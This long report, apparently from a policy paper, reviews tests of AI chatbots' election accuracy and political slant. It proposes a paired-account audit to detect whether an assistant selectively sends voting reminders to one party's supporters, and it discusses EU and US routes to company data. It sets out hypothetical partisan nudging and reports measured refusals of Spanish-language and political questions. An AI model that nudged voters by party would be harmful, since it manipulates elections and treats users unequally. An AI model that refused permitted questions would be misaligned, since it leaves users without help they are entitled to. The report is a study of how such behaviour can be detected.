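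OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered accurately and completely 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. The other four models, from xAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta, scored between 61% and 66%. Each model answered only 150 ordinary questions in English, once each, so the gap between the top two and the order of the bottom four could be due to chance, but the gap between the two groups is too large to be. ISD picked states with recent rule changes or lawsuits, so these scores are probably lower than they would be nationwide.

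The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a much bigger test. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, by its founder, Gardner (2026), reports on 151,872 answers from seven chatbots and AI search tools about the candidates and voting rules in 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. These rates come from the October sample, not the full set of answers, and Gardner does not give the sample's size, so their precision is unclear.

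Other tests found very different error rates. The nonprofit States United checked 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search in January and February. Its report, *AI and Elections* (2026), found no factual errors, compared with error rates of 8.2% and 6.9% the previous autumn. But ChatGPT left candidates out of 89% of its answers about who was running for governor. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Washington Post reporters Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for guides for addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to identify an address's congressional district 48% of the time, and ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. Error rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked, since a chatbot that can state a registration deadline may still be unable to list what is on the ballot.

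Errors can also affect one party's supporters more than the other's. In the ISD test, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. Gardner reports that 32% of Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. If citizens who ask in Spanish favour one party, that party's supporters get less help with voting. The Post's guides cover every county, so anyone with the data could also compare error rates in heavily Republican and heavily Democratic counties.

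### Testing the product people use

Anthropic disputed part of the nonprofit's result, saying that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test had run through the developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web interface.

The developer interface, which programmers use to build a model into their own software, leaves out much of what the company adds to its own app. On Claude.ai, Anthropic gives Claude standing instructions on political neutrality in every conversation and shows the banner pointing to TurboVote. A tester using the developer interface gets neither. De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of their six models this way and list this as a limitation.

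A similar dispute arose over tests in early 2024. Testers connected to several models through developer interfaces, and their experts rated half of the answers inaccurate, according to the testers' account in the Las Vegas Sun. Meta's Llama 2 invented a service called "Vote by Text" for Californians. Meta replied that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that the public would not use it to ask about elections.

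If the nonprofit is right about its web results, the interface made little difference to Claude's error rate. The interface matters much more when testing for selective reminders, because stored memories, banners, phone notifications and daily briefing cards are part of the consumer app. A company could send a reminder to millions of Democrats and no Republicans, and a tester using the developer interface would not see it.

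### What counts as slant

Anthropic tests for slant with pairs of prompts that take opposite sides of the same issue. Another AI model grades each pair of answers. According to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, the 2025 version used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and checked whether the model put equal effort into both sides, acknowledged counterarguments and was equally willing to answer both prompts. A model that writes three paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other scores badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 95% and 96% for two newer Claude models.

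The score does not measure which side the failures favour. At 95%, about 68 of 1,350 pairs fail. An erratic model whose failures favour the left and the right equally gets the same score as a model with a small consistent slant, whose failures all favour one side.

Graders can also disagree about what even-handed means. Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts, and the graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Suppose a chatbot writes a rousing speech for gun control but offers a polite summary of the debate when asked for a speech against it. The summary is not biased on its own, but a grader checking for equal treatment should still fail the pair.

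According to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the automated site The Stochastic Parrot, Anthropic's October even-handedness score was 99% for three models. The site tested two of them on 36 prompt pairs of its own, and an outside AI judge passed between 34 and 36. That is too few pairs to confirm or contradict the 99%, because even a perfect 36 would be consistent with a true rate as low as 90%.

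Other organisations define bias differently. In a Carnegie Endowment article, *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) say that OpenAI wants ChatGPT to have no political bias and pursues this mainly through "objectivity". Objectivity is judged in each answer, whereas even-handedness is judged by comparing two answers. The two standards can conflict, because if one party's claim is false, an objective chatbot should treat the two parties' claims unequally. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which training models to be truthful made them lean left, and they doubt that neutrality always serves the public.

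The company Forum AI tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with more than 3,100 questions and had experts judge each answer. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so more than half must have failed for some other reason. According to the newsletter Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, an answer could fail for a clear partisan lean or for citing an outlet that a foreign state controls. A correct and balanced answer could therefore fail because of one link, so the 90% does not measure slant.

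| Tester | What the tester compares | What passes even though it may favour one side |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Answers to two opposing requests | Pairs that treat a true and a false claim alike |
| OpenAI | Each answer with an ideal of objectivity | Objective answers that only one side gets |
| Forum AI | Each answer with an expert's judgement of accuracy, lean and sources | Sound answers that only one side gets |

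Some slant tests were designed in a way that could not detect a lean. Gardner's researchers asked chatbots about common attacks on Democratic candidates in ten close races, and the chatbots cited local news and partisan outlets more on those questions. The researchers did not ask matching questions about attacks on Republicans, so the results cannot show whether the chatbots treat the two parties' scandals differently.

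NPR also asked five chatbots whom to vote for, and four produced lists of candidates, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Such a list may be slanted, but a tester would have to ask again as a different kind of voter to find out whether the slant is selective.

### Answers that change with the user

The largest test of whether answers depend on the user dates from the 2024 presidential race. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) wrote 22 versions of each of 573 questions. Some versions only added an opening statement to the question, such as "I am a Democrat", "I am a Republican" or "I am Hispanic". The researchers put all 12,606 versions to 12 models almost every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers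 studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that they collected more than 16 million answers.

Nobody can read 16 million answers, so software turned each one into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers then calculated the cosine distance between the lists for two answers, u and v:

cosine distance = 1 − (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

The distance is 0 for identical answers and 1 for lists that share no numbers. Every model's answers to the same question differed by a baseline of about 0.08 when the stated identity changed. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers changed the most and GPT-4's generally the least. GPT-4o's answers changed little with most identities but clearly with the user's party.

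When Cen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the healthcare debate as a Democrat, for example, the answer opened with Democrats' support for wider access and affordability. For a Republican, it listed Republican priorities such as less government involvement, lower costs and more consumer choice. They judged the content similar but noticed differences in order, emphasis and wording, so the framing varied with the user's political leaning.

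Cosine distance measures how different two answers are, but not which party benefits from the difference. If the answer to Republicans left out the registration deadline, its distance from the answer to Democrats might be no greater than if it had listed the same facts in a different order.

Part of the 0.08 is also noise, because the models' answers drift from day to day even when the prompt is the same. Cen and colleagues used factual questions about the election process as a rough baseline, assuming that the user's identity should hardly matter there. Most models varied more than that on questions about the candidates and the election's significance. A better baseline would be the distance between a model's answers to exactly the same prompt on consecutive days, which anyone can calculate from the data Cen and colleagues have published.

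The study tested models through developer interfaces, and companies have since replaced those models. The researchers had considered testing the chatbot apps, but the apps limited the number of questions, and past chats affected the answers in ways that were hard to switch off. They would have needed new accounts every day to prevent this influence, which is what an auditor looking for selective nudging needs to measure.

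There is less evidence on stored memory, and the 2025 experiment that put political remarks into ChatGPT's memory used invented people. Metaxa and Engler mention studies in which models refused more often and gave less accurate information when users had weaker English, less education or a foreign background, but those studies did not test the effect of users' party. *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* (Hsu, September 2026) described a new MIT project to compare answers across demographics, political identities and places. The researchers told Hsu it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

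### A profile with a sceptical history

States United came closest to testing how a consumer product treats a user with a political history. Its researchers asked Google's AI search the same election questions in a private browser window and through an account used to browse sites sceptical of US elections. The private window often produced written summaries, which averaged 225 words in late January. The account with the sceptical browsing history received only lists of links all 79 times.

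Google started to replace summaries with links on about February 2, the day the researchers began to use the sceptical account. The private window then lost many of its summaries too. Without these dates, the results look as if Google withheld explanations from people who doubt elections. States United does not claim that the results differed by political view.

Its data might still contain one. From February 10 to 12 and again on February 19, summaries came back in the private window. If questions asked from the sceptical account on those days still got only links, the change of format cannot explain the gap. Even then, the account's politics would be only one possible explanation, because the other searches came from a private window rather than an account. Searches from a second account with an ordinary browsing history would have shown whether using an account was enough to cause the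 gap.

The researchers also asked Google's AI why the format had changed, and the reply mentioned accuracy, fewer invented facts and making money from search. This reply is almost worthless as evidence, because a model generates a plausible explanation from text it has learned or found and has no special access to the company's decisions.

### Why asking twice is not enough

Chatbots' wording is partly random. Suppose a chatbot includes a link to the state's election website in 70% of its answers, whoever asks. If a tester asks once as a Democrat and once as a Republican, exactly one of the two answers will have the link 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Metaxa and Engler found in preliminary work that a tester should repeat a prompt 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. That is enough to describe how a chatbot usually responds, but asking one question 20 times as a Democrat and 20 times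 as a Republican would reliably detect only a gap of around 40 percentage points or more.

When Cen and colleagues set the randomness to zero for models with no internet access, the answers still fluctuated for reasons the researchers could not identify.

Companies also change their models without saying so. In the 2024 data, many answers shifted abruptly on September 3, September 24 and October 2. OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o behind its interface at the time of the October shift. The researchers found no clear cause for the other two. The September 3 shift affected models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a change in the testing system is also worth checking as a cause. A limit on answer length cut off many replies from models with web search, which probably produced another apparent shift in mid-October.

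An auditor can test Republican and Democratic accounts in the same hour to avoid mistaking a chatbot update for a political difference. This fails if the company is trying out a new version on only some accounts, in which case the auditor has to test more accounts.

Memory creates a different problem because a tester's questions can change how the assistant later responds. If a tester asks about polling hours 20 times from one account, the assistant might send a reminder because the user seems very interested in them. Deleting the chat may not undo this. De la Fuente and colleagues used Meta's reset command after every question but could not be sure that it had cleared everything.

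Question-and-answer tests, however large, cannot detect the most important kind of selective nudge, which is an unprompted message such as a reminder to vote. They record only what a chatbot does when someone asks about voting.

### An audit of an assistant with memory

An audit that deals with these problems would need two months and about 80 accounts on the ordinary consumer app. These numbers are suggestions, chosen to detect large gaps.

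**Accounts.** In early September, the auditor creates 40 pairs of accounts, each pair with one fictional Democrat and one fictional Republican. The two accounts in a pair have the same phone model, app version, city, age and subscription, and the auditor opens them within the same hour. A coin toss decides which phone gets which user. In half of the pairs, each user states their party once, in passing, and in the rest they only imply it. With 40 accounts per party, the test can reliably detect a gap of about 30 percentage points between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who get a reminder.

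**Ordinary use.** Each account has about 20 chats a week for eight weeks, or 160 in all. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touch on politics, public policy or social issues, so about nine of the 160 should do so. The rest are about recipes, spreadsheets and travel plans, and both accounts in a pair send the same messages on the same day. The political chats must match in number, length and warmth. If the Republican account complains about taxes once while the Democratic account discusses the Senate every week, a reminder sent to everyone interested in politics will look partisan.

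**Voting questions.** For the last three weeks, half of the pairs ask neutral questions such as "When do the polls close?" and "How do the two Senate candidates differ on housing?" Both accounts in a pair ask at the same time, each in a new chat. Each account asks each question only two or three times, because further repeats add little information. If answers from the same account have a correlation of 0.3, twenty repeats are about as informative as three answers from separate accounts. To measure how much answers vary regardless of the user's politics, the auditor can put each question 20 times to fresh accounts with no political leaning.

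The other 20 pairs of accounts never mention the election, so any voting reminder they get is unrequested, which is the most important kind of nudge to detect. Twenty accounts on each side are enough to detect the difference between 80% and 20% exposure in the example of a state with 5 million voters.

The auditor records everything on the screen, along with lock-screen notifications, emails, daily briefing cards and banners, and notes each day on which an account got nothing. Someone has to open the app on all the phones at the same times of day, because otherwise a card that appears only in the morning would look selective.

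**Blind scoring.** People who do not know which account received each answer should score the answers. They first record countable features, such as whether an answer gives the deadline, links to an official site or is a refusal, and then judge the tone of the candidate comparisons. Phrases like "since you usually vote Republican" may reveal the account, so an assistant has to redact them and a person should check the redactions. Two scorers from different parties should rate the same sample, and an AI grader should score most of the answers only if it agrees with them.

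The analysis can be simple because the accounts come in pairs. Suppose that among the 20 silent pairs, only the Democrat got a reminder in 12, only the Republican in two, and both or neither in six. If the assistant ignored politics, each of the 14 uneven pairs would be equally likely to favor either party, and the chance of a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 in either direction would be 1.3%. The auditor should write this test down before September.

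An auditor who finds a gap in reminders between the parties' accounts would need to follow up while the election is still on. The auditor could clear the memory of some Republican accounts that got no reminder and have others say they have changed parties. If reminders start to arrive in both groups but not in accounts left alone, the stored leaning is the likely cause. If they start in all three groups, the company was probably still releasing the feature.

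If the audit finds no gap, the auditor needs to know whether the assistant had inferred the users' politics. The auditor can use each account to ask the assistant to guess which party its user supports, but only after the last measurement. If the assistant guesses wrong half the time, the audit has not tested whether it nudges users selectively by party. Correct guesses are only modest reassurance, because the system that sends notifications may not use the same information as the one that writes the answers.

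A serious weakness of the design is that the 80 accounts belong to fictional people, who are not in the voter file. A company that matched its customers' names and addresses to party registration would find no match for any of these accounts, and might treat them all the same while treating real Republicans less favorably. Using volunteers' real accounts would fix this, but the accounts would no longer form neatly matched pairs. The audit could also miss a reminder sent to only a small fraction of users, since the 80 accounts might include none of them.

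An auditor interested only in unprompted reminders could also run half of the test for much less money, by dropping the questions and the scoring and keeping the 20 silent pairs. That would take 40 phones and a few people to use them.

### Continuous monitoring

Metaxa and Engler argue that one-off audits are a poor fit for AI systems because the systems keep changing, their answers disappear, filters and other software around the model alter what users see, and different users see different things. An auditor who begins in September cannot find out how a chatbot would have answered a question in the spring if nobody asked it then. Metaxa and Engler therefore want researchers to put the same questions to many chatbots every day or week, for years.

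Metaxa and Engler's own system, AI Watchman, asks models about hundreds of topics each week and tracks refusals in particular. In September 2025, as the Texas legislature debated a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 appeared to refuse more questions about abortion, and a week later the rate was back to normal. In August, GPT-4.1 may have become more likely to refuse questions about Israel. They say that such data cannot prove what caused a change. Weekly data is still useful because ISD's test in June would have missed a week of refusals in October. Without it, an outsider who noticed those refusals would have had no normal rate to compare them with.

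Money is the main obstacle. Cen and colleagues spent $33,482 over less than four months, on top of $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google, and this covered only short answers without memory. Metaxa and Engler ask AI companies to offer cheaper access, foundations to fund shared systems, and legislators to protect researchers from lawsuits by companies that dislike the results.

Cheaper access through developer interfaces would help auditors detect slant and refusals, but not selective reminders. The background paper *LLM Civic Discourse Convening Topic Primer* says automated monitoring has to mirror how people really use chatbots. For reminders, this means keeping some of the paired accounts active between elections. By the next campaign, those accounts would have years of ordinary chats instead of eight weeks' worth, and the auditor would know how often each one gets a notification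 when there is no election.

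## Company records and the EU's data access law

Test accounts can show that one party's supporters got fewer reminders, but an auditor who has only those accounts must guess why. The company's records cover every real user and can show the rule used to choose who got reminders. Several earlier disputes might have ended within days if an outsider had seen the relevant records.

| Record | Dispute it could have settled |
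|---|---|
| Who was eligible, including everyone who opened the page | Whether enough of Epstein's conservative volunteers visited Google's home page in October 2020 |
| Who was in the holdout group | Whether Facebook's 2010 and 2012 holdouts were balanced between the parties |
| Who got the message, when, and on which app version | Whether Facebook's software bugs of 2012 hit one party's users harder |
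| The rule or model in force at that moment | Why Google's polling-place box appeared for "Harris" and not for "Trump" |
| The leaning the system had inferred, if any | Whether Google had "profiled" anyone as liberal, as Senator Johnson stated |

### Comparing users who are alike

Suppose an assistant's records cover 100,000 Democrats and 100,000 Republicans, all eligible for a voting reminder. This example uses only four combinations of phone, age and place to keep the table short.

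| Phone, age and place | Democrats | Share reminded | Republicans | Share reminded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, under 50, city | 40,000 | 80% | 15,000 | 74% |
| iPhone, 50 or over, suburb | 25,000 | 60% | 25,000 | 54% |
| Android, under 50, suburb | 20,000 | 40% | 20,000 | 34% |
| Android, 50 or over, rural | 15,000 | 20% | 40,000 | 14% |
| All users | 100,000 | 58% | 100,000 | 37% |

The raw gap is 21 percentage points. Much of it exists because Democrats in this example are more often young iPhone users in cities, who got the most reminders whatever their party. To remove that part, the auditor works out what share of Republicans would have got the reminder if they had the Democrats' mix of phones, ages and places:

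0.40 × 74% + 0.25 × 54% + 0.20 × 34% + 0.15 × 14% = 52%

The gap between 58% and 52% is 6 points, so the mix of users accounts for the other 15 points. With this many users, chance would rarely produce a gap of even half a point.

If the reminder had the same effect as a text from a stranger, the full 21 points would be worth about 46 votes, and the unexplained 6 points about 13. An auditor would start by asking about the 6 points. More Republicans may have switched off notifications, or a model may have sent the reminder to the users it predicted were most likely to tap on it. If the company has kept the model and its inputs, an engineer can rerun it on the same users, changing only their inferred leaning. Any change in the recipients would prove that the model used the leaning, but getting the same recipients would not fully clear the company, because the model could have used a proxy for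 party, such as a user's neighbourhood or favourite news site.

The 15 points could still result from a political choice, for instance if a manager released the reminder on iPhones first because their owners lean Democratic. Launch plans or staff messages might reveal that.

The records may also contain the company's guess at each user's political leaning, which is sometimes wrong. Comparing reminder rates by inferred leaning gives better evidence of what the system was doing, but estimating the effect on votes requires the gap in reminder rates between users grouped by their real leaning.

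### How Article 40 works

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) could open such records to outsiders. It puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Selective reminders would fit that description.

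Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data about these risks. Under paragraph 12, they can ask a company directly for data that anyone could see on its service, such as public posts. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure, according to the European Commission (2025). They can't use this route to get data on reminders, because a notification on somebody's phone is not public.

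Paragraph 4 covers internal data, which are much harder to get. An applicant must work for a research organisation, show that the data are necessary and proportionate, and promise to publish the results. The Irish media regulator also expects applicants to check first whether public data would be enough (Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*). Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, an authority that supervises the companies based there. The coordinator in the company's home country, which is Ireland for most of the large platforms, decides on the application.

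If the coordinator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it does not have the data or because handing them over would seriously endanger security or confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must propose an alternative rather than simply refuse, and it can ask for mediation. According to the law firm Matheson, a company in Ireland that thinks a researcher is entitled to no data may have to appeal against the request, within tight deadlines.

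The whole procedure can take up to 175 working days, according to Tech Policy Press, not counting any court case. A researcher who applied the day after an early November election might not get the data until the following July.

The DSA also never defines "data". According to a published summary of *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026), platforms prefer to interpret the word as meaning aggregated, anonymous datasets that they have defined in advance. Aggregated data would be enough for the reminder test, which needs only the counts in the table above. But a company that chose the categories in advance could leave out the phone type, or merge the four days that mattered into a two-month total.

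Researchers outside the EU can also apply, but only to study risks within the EU (Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14*). An American professor could therefore use Article 40 to study reminders before a German election but not before the US midterms.

### Requests and enforcement by late 2026

Regulators had received 49 applications for internal data by May 19, 2026, and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Four months later, at a conference in Hamburg, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said regulators had not yet approved any (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

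Catalina Goanta and Adriana Iamnitchi, who work at Dutch universities, applied for TikTok's data on the 2024 Romanian presidential election, in which hidden payments to influencers seemed to have helped some candidates. They applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. *If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that the Irish regulator rejected the application on February 19, 2026, about 15 months after the vote, because it failed five of seven criteria. They had not proved that they were researchers, because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. They had also said too little about security and about why they needed those data for those dates.

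They mostly blame themselves, and advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security officers from the start. This is sensible but favours large universities with time to spare, and an auditor who spots an odd reminder in October does not have time for such a procedure.

Applicants also have to ask for data they have never seen. The DSA requires companies to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called these superficial so far. She said researchers had asked for the results of platforms' A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users. Those requests are relevant to detecting selective nudging because withholding a voting reminder from a holdout group is an A/B test.

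The Commission's enforcement on researcher access has concerned public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data. Two months earlier, it had preliminarily found TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025)). SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) describes procedures so burdensome that researchers often ended up with partial or unreliable data. On November 30, 2026, Meta gave binding commitments on how users report illegal content and contest its decisions, but the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* lists none on researcher access.

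Cases under the Digital Services Act have been slow. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and reached a preliminary finding on scam advertisements on December 3, 2026 (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). A fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover may still deter a company, but if a case about a selective reminder took as long, it would end long after the election's winner took office.

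Article 40 also lets the Commission and the coordinator in the company's home country demand data themselves, without waiting for researchers, and make the company explain its algorithms. This is probably the only part of the law fast enough to help while a platform is still showing a reminder.

### Whether ChatGPT is covered

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot under the DSA's strictest rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with these rules, which include a duty to assess risks to elections (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Researchers will then be able to apply for access to OpenAI's internal data on ChatGPT.

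It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the data access law covers. The Commission based the designation on the 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, but many conversations never involve a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. But companies must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function is arguably one. A voting card in a daily briefing would raise the same question. OpenAI could call the card a separate product, while a regulator could reply that it draws on the user's searches and appears in the same app.

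No other assistant had its own designation by mid-October. The law applies more readily to assistants built into a designated service. X's risk assessment must cover Grok, for example, and the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch has requested data on the AI summaries in Google Search, which it suspects of drawing readers away from news sites (AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*). Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch is already using its access, but AlgorithmWatch describes only a request, which fits better with Weller's statement that nobody had approval. If the request succeeds, it will be the closest precedent for an audit of an assistant.

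### Political advertising and AI rules

Since October 2025, another EU regulation has required anyone who publishes a political advertisement to label it, name the sponsor and disclose how they targeted it. It also bans targeting online political ads using profiles of people's political opinions. The regulation can cover a company's own messages if they are designed to influence voting. A plain reminder to vote sent to everybody probably wouldn't count. A reminder sent only to people the company believed were Social Democrats might count, and would then almost certainly be illegal, but the regulator would first have to find out about it. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU in response to the regulation, so there are now fewer advertising records to inspect.

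Under the EU's AI Act, AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour count as high-risk, and their makers must build in automatic logs, which would be very useful to an auditor. But a general assistant has no such declared purpose, and the category excludes tools that only help organise a campaign. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. For the most capable general models, an EU code of practice treats "harmful manipulation" as a risk that signatories must assess. None of these rules gives outside researchers a right to data.

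### Access by invitation in 2020

Researchers with no legal right to a company's records need the company to invite them in, as Facebook did for its turnout experiments. The largest such collaboration since then came before the 2020 presidential election, when Meta, then called Facebook, worked with 17 outside academics on studies of Facebook and Instagram. Meta covered the costs but did not pay the academics, who published their plans in advance and had final say over the papers. Meta's employees handled the raw data.

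The results show what a company can measure when it chooses to. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) used a Meta model's estimate of each user's political leaning to examine the news that 208 million American users could have seen, did see and engaged with. It found that conservatives and liberals saw largely different news, and that most of the sources fact-checkers had marked as false had conservative audiences. Counting voting reminders by users' political leaning would have taken far less work, and would have answered the questions Sifry had put to Facebook eight years earlier.

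Meta had agreed to an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who took no money from the company. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but should not be a model for future collaborations. Meta had decided which kinds of study were possible, and the academics depended on its staff to learn what data existed. Outsiders in that position can check the answer to a question but may not know enough to ask a better one, such as a question about a reminder test that Meta's staff had never mentioned.

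From late September to late December 2020, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed instead of Facebook's usual ranked one and found no detectable effect on polarisation. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its usual ranking around Election Day, which cut the share of views going to unreliable news by about a quarter. The comparison group therefore saw less unreliable news than usual for more than half of the experiment. Guess and colleagues stood by their results and noted that they had warned in their paper that a different algorithm might have given different ones.

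The random assignment was sound, so the experiment correctly compared the two feeds as they were in those months. But readers who thought the result applied to Facebook's ordinary algorithm were mistaken, and most could not easily have known. Facebook had announced some of the emergency measures at the time. An auditor of reminders would need a complete, dated list of such changes, because a jump in the reminder rate on November 3 means little if the company changed the whole feed that day.

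### The position in the United States

American researchers have no equivalent of Article 40. The best-known proposal is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators from both parties introduced in 2022 and again in 2023. It would have required platforms to supply data to research projects approved by the National Science Foundation. It would also have protected researchers who use test accounts or collect data that users donate. In the House, Lori Trahan's Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act of 2022 would have set up a research access office at the Federal Trade Commission. Both bills expired without becoming law. The Senate bill covered services on which people share content with each other, so it might not have applied to chatbots.

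A new bill would face a constitutional challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to show in a feed. The same year, the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation, because the law probably forced them to speak on controversial subjects. Requiring a company to hand over counts of who got a reminder looks safer, because the counts are facts and the company doesn't have to express an opinion about them. A court could still object if the requirement's real purpose was to press a company into changing what it says about politics.

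A congressional committee can already subpoena a company's records, and the three senators who wrote to Pichai about Google's reminders could have pressed for a subpoena when he did not answer. But whether a committee issues one depends on which party controls it, so subpoenas are a poor basis for routine checks.

### Privacy, secrets and missing logs

Companies have told the EU that their data are too sensitive for researchers to handle. Weller remarked that some of these companies sell data, but the risk is still real. If a list of how millions of people probably vote leaked, some of them could lose their jobs, or suffer worse in some countries.

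For reminders, the auditor doesn't need such a list. The example above used 16 numbers, which were the counts of eligible and reminded people for each of two parties in four groups. A company could hide any individual by adding a random error of about ten to each number, and the 6-point gap would look the same.

Users' political leanings are the harder problem. European data protection law gives political opinions special protection, with an exception for research under safeguards. A count by party adds little danger if the company has already inferred its users' politics. Otherwise, an auditor who asked for one would be making the company build the database it would need for selective nudging. It would be better to ask a few thousand consenting users about their politics and match their answers to the log. This may be the only good option in Europe anyway, since there are no public lists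 of party registration there.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because counts reveal very little about how a model works. The model's code reveals more, but an inspector can examine it on the company's premises without taking a copy.

Logs can be incomplete without anyone lying, and the missing entries can make it look as if the parties were treated differently when they weren't. Suppose half of each party's supporters got a reminder, but an old version of the app failed to log half of its deliveries. If 30% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats had that version, the log would show 42.5% of Republicans reminded and 45% of Democrats. An auditor who didn't know about the logging fault would report a difference of 2.5 percentage points.

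A dishonest company could also edit the log. Outsiders can make this risky with a fairly simple procedure. Each evening, the company publishes a fingerprint of that day's log, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single entry. After the election, volunteers who have recorded their screens identify themselves, and the auditor compares their recordings with the log. If the company had falsely logged a reminder for one Republican in ten, a group of 50 Republican volunteers would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one person with a false entry. This only works if the company can't tell beforehand which users are recording.

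### Four remedies

A panel of consenting users linked to company logs would do most of this at modest cost. With two thousand people from each party, it could detect a gap of about 4 percentage points in reminder rates. Unlike a stand-alone volunteer panel, it would not depend on every phone recording properly, and the logs would also contain the rule that applied to each person. However, people who volunteer are unusual, so the panel might miss a nudge aimed at those who barely follow politics. Someone would also have to make the company take part.

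Published reminder rules would cost even less. A company could announce in September that every American adult who opens its app between October 20 and November 3 will see the same reminder once. A single screen recording without the reminder would then need explaining, and a few dozen from supporters of the same party would be a scandal. The rule has to be that plain, because a promise to remind "users who may find it helpful" commits the company to nothing. In Europe, companies could put their rules in the risk assessments they publish each year, which outside auditors check. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, caution that these documents are long and legalistic and do not establish whether users are safe. But the auditors do sometimes contradict the company. FTI Consulting, for example, rejected Pornhub's reasons for not checking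 ages across its site and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

A mandatory random holdout would measure how much a reminder changes turnout, which none of the other remedies can do. The holdout has to be large. If an assistant reached a quarter of America's roughly 170 million registered voters and withheld the reminder from 1% of them, the holdout could reliably detect an effect of about 0.21 percentage points, slightly less than the effect of a text from a stranger. A 1% holdout in a state with 5 million registered voters could detect only effects above about 1.2 points. The nationwide holdout would reduce turnout by about 900 votes, spread over both sides. Some people will think it wrong to withhold voting information from anyone for the sake of a measurement, and Facebook stopped its own holdouts in 2014 after they aroused suspicion.

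A public draw would remove much of that suspicion. The company could fix its list of users first, then use a lottery number to choose who gets no reminder. Each user could check whether they had been picked. Anyone who wasn't picked but still got no reminder would know that the draw wasn't the reason. The company could no longer use random selection as an easy excuse, though a bug or an old phone could still be the cause.

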